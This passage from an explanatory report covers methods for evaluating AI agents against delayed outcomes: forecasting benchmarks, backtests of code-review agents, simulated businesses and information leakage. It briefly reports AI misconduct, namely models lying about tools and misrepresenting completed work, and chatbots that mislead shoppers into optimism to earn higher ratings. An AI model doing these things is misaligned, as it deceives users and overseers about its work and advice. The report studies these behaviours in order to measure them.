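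About 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. That is accurate enough to separate common failures from very rare ones, but a forecast of 10 per 100,000 could mean a real rate as low as 1 or as high as 110. In the main paper, which used three of the models, forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with OpenAI's recent data. Forecasts made with WildChat identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

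The forecasts were much worse for the six categories of failure connected with agents' work, such as lying about tools or misrepresenting completed work. Errors there were about 37 times as large as in the other categories, probably because WildChat consists mostly of short chats without tools. Hiding the model's written reasoning from the grader had a smaller effect on average, raising the error for misaligned conduct from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0.

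Outsiders can make such forecasts but can't find out whether they came true. WildChat's conversations also came from people using older versions of ChatGPT, so the dataset may not be as accurate for another company's models as it is for OpenAI's.

### Live forecasting benchmarks

Live forecasting benchmarks apply prospective grading to a steady supply of new questions about public events. The best documented is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Each round has 500 questions (Dominus 2026, *The Copier Line*). Half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and a program generates the other half from databases on subjects such as share prices and armed conflicts. The system collects new questions and resolutions every night, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

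A new system must wait 50 days to appear on the main leaderboard, because the organisers found they need about that long to estimate performance reliably. A preliminary leaderboard uses only database questions and lists a system once 225 of them have resolved, which typically takes about ten days.

The main comparison is with superforecasters, people with exceptionally accurate forecasting records. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. A system from Cassi AI led, followed by entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. The institute's earlier extrapolation, reported in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, put parity in May 2027, with a 95% interval starting in April 2026.

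The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, on different questions from the newer systems. The institute adjusts for difficulty, acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable with time, and plans a new human round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* makes the sound point that with so many AI entries, one might eventually win by chance.

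How good a ForecastBench score looks depends on the baseline it is compared with. The benchmark gives entrants the market's probability for each market question, so an entrant can do fairly well by copying it. Dominus, a pseudonymous analyst, calculated that copying would score 70.9 on the benchmark's 0–100 scale in August 2026, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters and 76.6 for Cassi's system. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 68.1 with the market probability and 51.5 without it. Answering 50% every time scores 50. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the probability they had received, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests.

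Dominus also found that the superforecasters' published score had fallen by 4.7 points in four months, although their forecasts hadn't changed. The scale depends on the difficulty of the whole question pool, and that difficulty had risen. An evaluator who wants to compare scores across years should therefore keep the individual forecasts, outcomes and baselines.

People and AI systems answer the same questions in tournaments on Metaculus, a forecasting platform. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a lead too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by about 20 points. In September 2026, an AI won the separate Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence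 now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

*FutureX* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is built for agents that can search the web. These agents could look up the answer to a question about the past, which is a good reason to test them on questions about the future. *FutureX* draws its questions continuously from 195 websites, and the conference version (2026) covers 25 models and agents.

These results don't show that an AI system can forecast outages at a payments company. The organisers choose questions with public sources and clear resolution dates, which many safety questions lack. Conditional claims such as claim B may also be harder to forecast. Astral Codex Ten reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones in a Forecasting Research Institute test about a year earlier.

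### How many resolved cases a comparison needs

Suppose the payments company wants to compare two agents, one whose approved changes cause outages 5% of the time and one at 10%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level. The usual approximation for the number of resolved cases per agent is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

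where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two outage rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% test and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With the rates above,

$$n = \frac{7.84 \times (0.0475 + 0.09)}{0.0025} \approx 430$$

The company needs about 430 resolved approvals for each agent. If a fifth of cases turn out to be void, it has to start with about 540.

Smaller differences take many more approvals to detect. Telling a 2% outage rate from 3% takes about 3,800 resolved approvals per agent. If each agent approves 20 changes per working day (again an illustrative number), it makes 430 approvals in about a month, and the last of them resolves six months later. For 3,800 approvals, the company would wait about fifteen months in all.

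The formula assumes outages are independent. If one faulty software library causes ten outages, those ten failures provide much less information than ten separate mistakes. The company should set the scoring date in advance. If it checks the results every week and stops as soon as one agent is significantly ahead, it will too often declare a difference that doesn't exist.

### When the model is replaced before its score arrives

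The main drawback of waiting is that the developer may have replaced the model by the time the score arrives. GPT-5 entered ForecastBench on 31 August 2025 and was due on the leaderboard on 20 October, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025). OpenAI's sample of real conversations with GPT-5.1 begins on 12 November, about three weeks later. A 180-day test of GPT-5.1 starting that day would have ended in May 2026, after OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

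A score that arrives too late for the release decision can still show whether an earlier, cheaper grade was any good. As an illustration, if 15 of the 60 approved changes that the payments company's judge flagged later cause outages, against 10 of the other 740, the outage rate is 25% for flagged changes and about 1% for the rest. The company would then have good reason to take the same judge's flags seriously when it tests the next agent.

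Late results can also improve the forecasting method, as OpenAI's did when the errors for GPT-5.4 exposed weaknesses in the simulated environment. Developers can use the results in training and as the baseline for the next model, but they are a weaker guide to how that model will behave. Lying about tools became three times as common between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and a developer relying on the old rate would have missed the increase.

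The company can get some of the evidence sooner by asking the agent for predictions over different periods. The agent might state the probability of an outage within 7, 30 and 180 days, so the first scores arrive while the company is still using that version. A good score at 7 days wouldn't show that the agent can recognise faults that take months to appear, so the company should report the three scores separately.

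## Running the task on past cases or in a simulated future

An evaluator who can't wait 180 days for outcomes can run the system on old cases whose outcomes are already known, which is called a *backtest*. She can also run it in a simulator, a program that computes the consequences of each decision and can cover months in minutes. Both methods base the labels on events rather than a judge's opinion, but those events are past or simulated, and she wants to know how the system will do next year.

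### A backtest on two years of software changes

A backtest, as FutureSearch's *Backtesting with LLMs* explains, asks how a model's predictions would have compared with events if someone had run the model in the past. Suppose the payments company wants to test its agent on changes from the past two years, which human engineers reviewed at the time. (All the company's numbers in this section are illustrative.)

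The company first chooses a decision date, and the agent may not have any information from after that date. In code review, the decision date for each change is the day its author submitted it. The company can use only changes from the first 18 months, because later ones haven't had their full 180 days and the only ones with a final outcome are those that have already failed.

It then draws its cases from every change that was open for review in those 18 months, including routine ones that nobody remembers. Say there were 10,000 changes and the engineers approved 8,000. The other 2,000 have no outcomes, so the backtest can't score the agent for approving a change that the engineers turned down.

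For each case, the company reconstructs what a reviewer could have known: the code just before the change, the test results, the author's earlier work, and any incidents that engineers had already traced. Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024) did this in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, where they backtested models that predict which software changes at Meta will cause severe incidents. They calculated every input to their simplest model as of the moment the change went live.

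Rebuilding the past is harder for a system that searches the web. FutureSearch, which builds AI forecasting systems, collects 10,000 to 20,000 web pages for each question while the question is still open. Its agents later search only those saved pages, because live pages could reveal the result. A set of 1,500 questions required about 15 million pages. FutureSearch can test its best models only on events from the last few months, since older news may be in their training data. The payments company can go back further with its private incident log, provided nobody trained the model on it.

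The outcomes go into a separate file that neither the agent nor the people writing its instructions can open. This file needs a rule for linking outages to changes. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) covers only outages that engineers at a large technology firm could attribute to one change. That gives clean labels but leaves out outages caused by a combination of two changes that were each harmless alone.

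The agent reviews the cases, and the company freezes its answers before anyone matches them to the outcomes. If an engineer looks at the results and improves the instructions, the next run on the same cases is no longer a fair test. The company could instead adjust the agent on the first 12 months of cases and save the last six months for a single final run.

### What happens when the cases come from incident reports

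Cases are easy to find in incident reports because engineers have already named the change in them. Suppose 160 of the 8,000 approved changes caused an outage, a rate of 2%. Engineers wrote reports on all 160 and on another 240 changes that they first suspected and later cleared. If the company samples only changes with a report, the failure rate in the sample will be about 40%.

The agent's warnings will also look far more accurate than they are. In the table, we assume that the agent flags 75% of the changes that caused outages and 10% of the harmless ones.

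| | All 8,000 approved changes | The 400 with an incident report |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that caused an outage | 160 | 160 |
| Failure rate | 2% | 40% |
| Outage-causing changes flagged | 120 | 120 |
| Harmless changes flagged | 784 | 24 |
| Share of flags that were correct | 13% | 83% |

A company that relied on the right-hand column would expect five out of six warnings to be correct, then discover after launch that most were false alarms. In practice, changes that engineers once suspected probably look riskier than average, so the agent would flag more than 24 of them. But the sample would still be missing 7,600 uneventful changes. It correctly measures only the share of outage-causing changes that the agent catches, and only because every outage had a report.

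If running the agent on all 8,000 changes costs too much, the company can use the 160 that caused outages and a random 392 (5%) of the rest, counting each of those 392 twenty times. This takes 552 runs and keeps the failure rate at 2%. Somebody outside the agent's team has to draw the sample, because the selection depends on the outcomes.

In their training data, Abreu and colleagues raised the share of changes that had caused severe incidents to one in six so that the models had enough examples to learn from. They did not adjust the test data, in which 305 of about 181,000 changes, or 0.17%, had caused such incidents.

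### The simple rule to beat

The company also needs to know whether a much cheaper method would have done as well. At Meta, the models rank changes by risk, and the company holds back the riskiest 5%, 10% or 50%, depending on how cautious it wants to be. The table shows the share of severe incidents each method would have caught.

| Method | Holding back 5% | Holding back 10% | Holding back 50% |
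|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 5% | 10% | 50% |
| Logistic regression | 18.7% | 27.9% | 84.6% |
| StarBERT, a language model | 11.5% | 23.6% | 68.9% |
| iDiffLlama-13B, without fine-tuning on incidents | 12.1% | 22.6% | 75.7% |
| iDiffLlama-13B, fine-tuned on incidents | 26.2% | 42.3% | 88.5% |

The logistic regression is a formula that weighs about a dozen facts, such as how many files a change touches and whether those files have been involved in an incident before. All five language-model versions that Abreu and colleagues tested beat random choice, but three did worse than the formula at every level, and only the fine-tuned iDiffLlama did better at every level.

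At the 5% level, it would have caught about 23 more incidents, 80 compared with 57. To catch those 80, Meta would have had to hold back roughly 9,050 changes, fewer than one in a hundred of which would have caused a severe incident.

A badly chosen rule makes the comparison too easy. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, 2026) found that at Prime Video, the structural complexity of the code predicts risk much better than the number of lines added or deleted, which is a noisy predictor. A rule that flags the longest changes would therefore be a weak baseline for the payments agent.

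### A simulated quarter at a wholesaler

Unlike a backtest, a simulator can show how the world would have responded to a decision nobody took, although only according to its own rules. Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026), in *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, put 16 language models in charge of buying for a simulated fruit and vegetable wholesaler. Their benchmark, SMB Bench, dates from November 2026 and covers 90 days of trading.

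Each simulated morning, the model starts a new conversation with only its own notes and the firm's records. It orders stock and decides whether to "cover" shortfalls by buying the missing goods locally, at about 2.5 times the wholesale price, so that restaurants and caterers receive their full orders. The simulator then plays out the day. The model's score is the change in the value of the business over the quarter.

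The 18 tasks cover six businesses, each under three conditions. In normal quarters, short deliveries don't affect later orders. In customer-loss quarters, the firm loses two-thirds of a customer's orders after three weeks of deliveries that are 10% short. In supplier-shock quarters, customers react in the same way, and the cheapest supplier also becomes unreliable from day 21. The three conditions look identical on the first morning, so the model can only infer which one it is in from what happens later.

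Bansal and his co-authors ran each model three times on each task and got 859 scores from 864 attempts. The table shows average profit per quarter for the three best models, the worst model, and a fixed buying rule that orders enough to meet expected demand plus a small buffer.

| Buyer | All 18 tasks | 6 normal quarters | 12 quarters with delayed customer loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | \$7,749 | \$10,145 | \$6,551 |
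| Gemini 4 Carbon | \$7,703 | \$9,346 | \$6,881 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | \$7,275 | \$12,545 | \$4,640 |
| Fixed buying rule | \$6,412 | \$10,051 | \$4,592 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −\$8,667 | −\$117 | −\$12,942 |

Only those three models beat the fixed rule on average. A scripted program that follows experienced wholesalers' practices made \$10,795, well ahead of all of them.

The models' notes were often better than their decisions. Nine of the models played 323 quarters in which customers reacted to short deliveries. In 69 of these, the model wrote that orders were falling because of its own shortfalls. A judge who graded the notes would have given credit for all 69, but the model covered every customer within three mornings of writing this in only 12 of them.

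Bansal and colleagues could also replay a quarter from any morning with a different decision. In 50 cases, GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol had written that it should order more of a product that kept running out, but the model raised the order in only 8. When the team replayed those episodes with the extra orders placed, the value of the quarter rose by 1.3% to 2.7% of sales. No evaluator could replay the manufacturer's case with the supplier contract that its board rejected.

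The task has to run for the whole quarter before the score means much. In an earlier experiment, the team trained a model on the quality of individual onion orders. Its scores on those orders improved, but profit over 90 days fell because products share delivery trucks, storage space and cash.

### Separating a response from drift

A model that covers more customers late in the quarter may have noticed that short deliveries drive them away. It may also just become more cautious as time passes. To separate the two, Bansal and colleagues compared each model with itself in normal quarters, where there is no customer loss to notice:

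$$\text{response} = (C_{88} - C_{14}) - (N_{88} - N_{14})$$

Here $C$ is the percentage of customers' product lines that the model covers in customer-loss quarters, $N$ is the same percentage in normal quarters, and the subscripts are days. Claude Fable 5.1 raised its cover by 13.2 percentage points in customer-loss quarters and by 25.6 points in normal quarters, so the measured response is 13.2 − 25.6 = −12.4 points. The increase in customer-loss quarters would look like learning without the comparison to normal quarters.

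None of the 15 models with the necessary data had a 95% interval entirely above zero. Some models may still have responded. Gemini 4 Argon already covered everything by day 14, so it had no room to rise. Anything a model learned in the first two weeks also doesn't count. Some intervals are also very wide. The estimate for Claude Fable 5.2 was +20.2 points, with an interval from −3.8 to +44.2.

Individual runs sometimes show a clear response. In one, Gemini 4 Argon covered two customers on day 2, detected by day 10 that the other four had roughly halved their orders, and covered those four the same morning. The audit suggests that no model reliably responded this way, at least after day 14.

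### Showing the judge a simulated outcome

A simulator can also show a judge an outcome before she gives her opinion. Developers often train chatbots on people's ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and usually collect the ratings as soon as a conversation ends. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that such a rating includes a forecast. For example, a shopper who highly rates a chatbot's advice on which television to buy expects the television to suit her, and the chatbot can get a better rating by making her too optimistic. They propose using a model to simulate her decision and its result, and showing the rater the result before she rates the conversation.

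The researchers tested the method mainly in an invented shop, where the chatbot knew the price and eight features of three products and the shopper had to ask about them. During training, a larger language model acted as the shopper, simulated the outcomes and gave the ratings. The researchers knew which product each shopper needed, so they could calculate the true value of the advice. Buying nothing scored 0 and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so paying \$500 when \$400 would have been enough scored 0.8.

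Two hundred people then used one of two chatbots.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning whether the product was suitable | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

An evaluator who saw only the first row would have called the two chatbots equally good. The difference appeared only when people learned what they had bought. This is also some evidence that the method carries over from simulated raters to human ones, although the people were shopping in an invented shop and never had to use the product.

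Liang and colleagues argue that the method works even if the simulator makes mistakes. If the simulator never sees the conversation, its mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot told the shopper, so the chatbot gains nothing by misleading her. That seems right for persuasion, but a simulator that consistently overrated one brand would still reward a chatbot for recommending it.

The shop was also an easy case because the outcome was whether the product had the required feature. The researchers accept that longer chains of cause and effect would need more elaborate simulations. For the payments agent, the simulator would have to predict which changes cause outages. If it could do that reliably, the company should use it as its reviewer.

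### Nine invented futures for trading agents

In *FORESIGHT-9*, Luo, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a ranking based on history holds in other circumstances. They built four trading agents by combining each of two frameworks, FactorMiner and AlphaCrafter, with each of two language models, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Each agent developed its trading signals on market data from 2020 to 15 July 2026. They then froze what the agents had learned, replayed it on the same history, and ranked the agents by return.

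Each agent then traded through nine synthetic futures that run to the end of 2035, including a debt crisis, an energy blockade and a pandemic. The agents could continue to learn during these futures.

| Agent | Rank on history | Median rank in the nine futures | Futures in which it came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactorMiner with DeepSeek | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| AlphaCrafter with GPT | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| FactorMiner with GPT | 3 | 1 | 5 |
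| AlphaCrafter with DeepSeek | 4 | 2 | 3 |

The team compared the rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for exactly opposite ones:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $d_i$ is the difference between an agent's two ranks and $n$ is the number of agents. In the second future, where the world's technology splits into rival blocs, the agents finished in the order of the median ranks above. The differences are 3, 1, 2 and 2, and their squares add up to 18, so $\rho$ is $1 - 108/60 = -0.8$.

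The median over the nine futures was also −0.80. The mean was −0.42, and individual futures ranged from −1.0 to +0.8. Only 17 of the 54 comparisons between two agents had the same result as on the historical data.

These results don't justify choosing the agent that did worst on past data. Four agents can finish in 24 orders, four of which give a correlation of −0.80 or lower, so a single future would produce one that low by chance one time in six. The nine futures also aren't independent tests, because they all use the same four agents and historical ranking. Luo and colleagues ran each combination once and rightly claim no statistical significance. When they ranked the agents by return relative to risk instead, the median correlation was −0.20 and half of the pairs kept their order, about what chance would produce.

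The historical test was also weaker than a proper backtest, as the team acknowledges. It scored the agents on the data they had learned from, whereas Abreu and colleagues tested on later changes. It also compared frozen agents with agents that were still learning. The result is a good reason to distrust replays on training data, but less informative about backtests on unseen data.

The simulated futures may have favoured certain strategies. A team of AI agents proposed and debated the scenarios, and a program then moved prices towards preset end points with random variation along the way. A rule that restored equal holdings in all 15 assets every ten trading days beat 31 of the 36 agent runs, while buying equal holdings and leaving them alone beat only 3. Luo and colleagues warn that how they built the price paths may explain part of this gap.

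Trading is probably an unusually hard case because, as FutureSearch notes, a pattern in the market can disappear when other traders notice it. Software faults don't respond to a reviewer like this, although programmers may learn what gets past it. There is also some evidence that models of software risk work on code from groups they weren't trained on. In a second part of Meta, where it had not been trained, the fine-tuned iDiffLlama caught 21.9% of severe incidents at the 5% level, compared with 11.9% for the local formula. This result doesn't show that the model would still work years later.

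### When next year's cases are different

The work itself can change quickly. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, report that the average human-written change grew by 105.9% in lines of code within a year. Changes per developer rose by 51%, and the team attributes over 80% of that rise to AI agents. A backtest on two-year-old changes would probably contain shorter changes and fewer written with AI. The payments company can check for this problem by scoring AI-written changes separately and seeing whether the agent's lead over the simple rule shrinks in the most recent months.

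Live results need the same care over which cases they include. Changes handled by Meta's automated review system had production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes. But the system handles only changes that have passed a series of filters, usually including a low risk score, so their incident rate should be lower even if the automated reviews add nothing. Adams and colleagues say the comparison isn't causal. A fairer comparison would use equally low-risk changes that people had reviewed.

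A long list of cases may also cover very few situations. The Meta backtest ran from July to early October 2023, so it didn't include Black Friday, one of the events the company wanted the model for. FutureSearch reports that a paper portfolio based on its forecasts for the S&P 500 companies returned 26.6% between August 2025 and May 2026, compared with 16.9% for the index. Those forecasts cover about 500 companies but only one nine-month period.

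The payments company can use its 18 months to compare two agents over six quarters. If the agents were equally good and the quarters independent, one of them would still lead in at least five quarters about 22% of the time, and in all six about 3% of the time. A result of five quarters to one is therefore weak evidence, even if it is based on thousands of changes.

Simulated results also depend on the assumptions built into the simulator. Bansal and colleagues based walk-in demand on public retail data, but wrote their own rule for how customers react to short deliveries. They also chose their 18 tasks from 42 candidates, keeping delayed effects only if ignoring them did a buyer enough damage. That is reasonable for a test of delayed consequences, but the average score therefore doesn't describe an ordinary set of businesses.

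Results may not carry over even within one simulator. The team developed a smaller model and its instructions using a fifth business, where the final version made an average of \$2,419 a quarter. On the sixth, which they had kept for the final test, it lost \$4,495. The sixth business was harder, and even GPT-6 Astra made only \$1,969 there. But the smaller model also lost money because it kept ordering from the business's only supplier with next-day delivery after that supplier became unreliable.

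An evaluator can vary a doubtful assumption and see whether the models' ranking changes. The three conditions in SMB Bench allow a rough version of this. With no customer loss, Claude Fable 5.2 did best of the three leading models, and Gemini 4 Carbon did worse than the fixed rule. In the quarters with customer loss, Gemini 4 Carbon came first. A wholesaler choosing between them would need to know how its own customers react to short deliveries.

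## How later information leaks into a backtest

A backtest is fair only if the system has no information from after the decision date. *Leakage* occurs when such information reaches the system or its grader. It can happen through the choice of questions, the search engine, the model's training data, or a disguised case that the model recognises anyway.

### Questions that give away their answers

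A question's presence in a backtest can reveal its answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a backtest built in 2025 could include the question only because she had already died. A system given the date of the test could therefore answer "no" without any information about her health.

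The payments company avoids this leak by using only changes that have had their full 180 days. If it also included newer changes with a final outcome, all of them would be failures, and an agent that worked this out could correctly flag every one.

Paleka and colleagues looked for this problem in published datasets. Halawi and colleagues had collected questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, including whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. That question could resolve by January 2024 only if the answer was "yes". At least 3.8% of the dataset had resolved early in this way and needed no forecasting. In a dataset by Tao and colleagues, at least 10% of the questions were trivial. If a system with an average Brier score of 0.20 got that 10% exactly right, its score would improve to 0.18.

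The leak can be larger when someone writes the questions afterwards from news reports, which mostly cover things that happened. For example, a dataset by Dai and colleagues includes the question of whether a body will turn up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which hardly anyone would ask in advance. Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on such questions, and it reached about 80% accuracy on later ones without search results. (The main text gives this figure for yes/no questions, but the appendix gives it for four-option questions, where guessing scores 25%.) On questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold, the same approach scored only 55% and 59%.

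Their remedy is to keep a question only if the evaluator could have confirmed every possible answer by the day of the test.

### Search engines that return later pages

Many forecasting systems search the web, and evaluators often rely on the search engine's date filter to exclude later pages. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*. For each of 393 resolved Metaculus questions, they collected about 100 pages, using filters that should have excluded anything from after the question opened. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, then rated how much each page revealed about the answer.

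| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with information from after the cutoff | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with at least one page containing a major leak | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with at least one page revealing the answer | 41.0% | 54.8% |

Some pages had changed since publication. A database of missile launches dated from 2017, but its owners updated it through 2023. In other cases, the article was old but a "related articles" box beside it was new. One page listed its last update as 2020 but mentioned that Finland joined NATO in 2023, so checking the page's own date wouldn't have caught the leak. Omissions can also leak information. If a timeline of US–Iran conflict runs to 2025 and lists no war, the reader can infer that there was no war by 2024.

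To measure the effect on scores, El Lahib and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b forecast 93 yes/no questions from 2025. Without any pages, its Brier score was 0.244. With only leak-free pages, it was 0.242, and with only the pages that contained major leaks or the answer, it was 0.108. (The paper's abstract rounds this to 0.10.)

An evaluator should expect a smaller gap than that across a whole backtest. The team chose the 93 questions because each had at least one page that revealed the answer, and it gave the model about five leaky pages per question without the roughly 70 clean pages that would normally accompany them. A system that reads only the first ten results will also find fewer leaks than the table suggests. The ratings are fairly reliable. On 134 pages that people also rated, the model gave the same rating 76% of the time, and most disagreements were between neighbouring ratings.

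Backtests on older questions are more exposed to later information because pages have had longer to change. On Google, 46% of the pages for questions from 2021 and 2022 contained later information, compared with 27% for questions from 2025.

An evaluator can add more filters. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a system with four: the search engine's date filter, a language model that looks for later information in the text, date limits on the system's other tools, and a block on websites that publish the answers. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) describes a check on the forecast itself. The check flags any evidence that may postdate the cutoff and makes the model answer again without it.

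Filters can't correct how search results are ranked, though. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a limit of December 2018, the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became internationally famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic. Even if every page predated the cutoff, the selection would still give clues about later events. Removing an updated page also removes its original version, which may have supported the wrong answer and made the question harder.

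### A frozen archive

A more reliable remedy is to search a copy of the web that has not changed since the decision date, as FutureSearch does with its saved pages. In *Hindcast*, Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) built a public archive of about 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments from January 2024 to January 2026. Its search returns only items created before the decision date, so the evaluator doesn't have to trust the model to ignore later ones.

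The team tested nine open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on 216 resolved questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. Searching the archive improved the Brier score of eight models. The largest relative improvement was for Qwen3-32B, from 0.234 to 0.179. Searching helped most on sports and awards but made forecasts worse on entertainment, where most questions asked whether a song would reach number one. Most songs don't, and models without search usually predicted that they wouldn't. Models with search found enthusiastic fans and treated their enthusiasm as evidence that the song would reach number one.

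Retrieval can still help when the system can't read later information, but the size of the benefit is less certain because Ye and colleagues used the outcomes to choose their questions. A language model that knew each result rated how strongly the archive supported the correct side, and the team kept only questions with strong evidence. The team then balanced the "yes" and "no" answers, although 83% of the resolved markets it started from had ended in "no". Retrieval would probably help less on ordinary questions.

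The archive may also have a small leak, because it includes only items with a voting score of at least 5, and some of those votes may have come after the decision date. Freezing the archive does not affect what the models learned in training, so the team relied on models that predated the period its questions covered.

### What the model already knows

A model's *weights* are the numbers it learns in training, and they can store facts about the events an evaluator wants it to predict. Developers publish a *knowledge cutoff*, the date after which they say the model saw no training data. Paleka and colleagues note that developers publish this date to warn users about outdated answers, not to support backtests. The date may cover only the main stage of training, and later stages may use newer material.

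The researchers' example of knowledge from after the cutoff is inconclusive. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cutoff for GPT-4o. The researchers asked the August 2024 version when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, and its response was that it had no record of a meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They acknowledge that the date may have been a guess, since the press was already discussing a November visit in October.

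*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) estimated the cutoff by asking models 1,713 questions about news events and finding the date when their answers became much worse. For the same version of GPT-4o, that date was 29 October 2023, which agrees with OpenAI's. But the model declined to answer 99% of the questions about later events, so the test can't show whether it could have answered any of them correctly.

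The stated cutoff can also be too late. According to Pęzik and colleagues, OpenAI gave July 2024 as the cutoff for gpt-oss-120b, but the model's answers were much worse for events from September 2023 onward. When asked for its cutoff, the model answered September 2021.

Asking a model whether it knows particular facts is no safer. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on US economic statistics, share prices and interest-rate decisions. GPT-5 chose the right answer for 76% of the facts that a simple rule couldn't guess, but claimed to know only 38% of the full set. Of the facts from its knowledge period that it claimed not to know, it got 75% right. On facts from after that period, it got 33% right, not far above the 27% expected by chance. An evaluator who kept only the cases the model claimed not to know would therefore keep many that it did know.

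Different tests can give very different dates for when a model's knowledge ends. Meta states a cutoff of December 2023 for Llama 3.3 70B. Pęzik and colleagues used news questions and put the likely end of its knowledge at October 2023, while Qian and colleagues found that its accuracy on economic facts fell to chance after mid-2021. The model probably remembers major news better than monthly statistics. An evaluator should therefore test a model's memory with the kind of facts the backtest uses, and shouldn't take a low score as proof that the model never saw the outcomes.

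### The release date as a safe bound

The release date is a safer limit than the stated cutoff because a model's training data can't include events that happen after its release. Pęzik and colleagues consider this a hard limit for open-weight models but a less reliable one for models available only through the developer's service, because the developer could update them. The instructions that a developer adds to each conversation can also contain news. Those for Anthropic's Claude reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, although the model's knowledge ended in November 2024. FutureSearch reports that it has never seen later updates leak into a model in its tests, but its business depends on this kind of backtest.

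If the payments company uses the release date as the cutoff, every change in the backtest must be newer than the model and at least 180 days old, so the company can't backtest a model until about six months after its release. For a new model, it might as well freeze the agent's answers now and wait for the outcomes.

The company can use older changes because its incident log is private, but public information can still reveal how a change turned out. Suppose an old change installed a public software library, and a month later someone discovered a serious flaw in that library. A model that had read about the flaw would flag the change for a reason no reviewer could have known at the time. The company should score such cases separately.

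### Telling the model to ignore what it knows

It would be much easier to tell the model to answer as if the date were earlier. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested this on nine models, using 201 questions that resolved before all of the models' cutoffs and 276 that resolved after all of them. Without special instructions, the models did much better on the older questions. Telling them to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023 removed 48% of this advantage.

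The instruction removed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suggest that information about heavily reported events is harder for a model to suppress.

Reading the model's reasoning doesn't solve the problem, because a model can give a sensible historical argument for an answer it already has. When asked for step-by-step reasoning, models specially trained to reason kept to the cutoff in 98.8% of their explanations. Their Brier scores were still 0.097 better on the older questions, compared with 0.067 for the other models.

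The newer questions might have been harder, so Li and colleagues checked how people did on both sets. Human forecasts from each question's first two weeks had Brier scores of 0.232 on the older questions and 0.243 on the newer ones. That difference is far too small to explain the models' advantage.

They also compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, which they treated as having seen the answers, scored 0.136 (lower is better). GPT-5.1, which has an earlier cutoff, scored 0.204, even though it did slightly better than DeepSeek on questions that neither had seen. This is good evidence of leakage, but it depends on DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff, which Qian and colleagues say its developer never stated publicly.

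Qian and colleagues found an even clearer failure with GPT-5. Telling the model to answer as of a past date cut the share of cases in which it claimed to already know the outcome from 39% to 1%. Its accuracy hardly changed, so the instruction mostly affected how the model described its answers.

Li and colleagues recommend against using any events from before the cutoff. The evidence supports this advice for any test of absolute skill, especially on well-known events. The business result suggests that some obscure subjects may be less affected, but an evaluator would have to show that for her own cases.

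### Models trained only on old text

Some researchers keep out later knowledge by training a new model only on text from before a chosen date. Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DatedGPT*, trained twelve models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. They selected web pages by the date a crawler collected them, which excludes later text even if a page's date is wrong. They also built the follow-up training examples from each year's pages, because examples written by a modern model could have introduced later facts.

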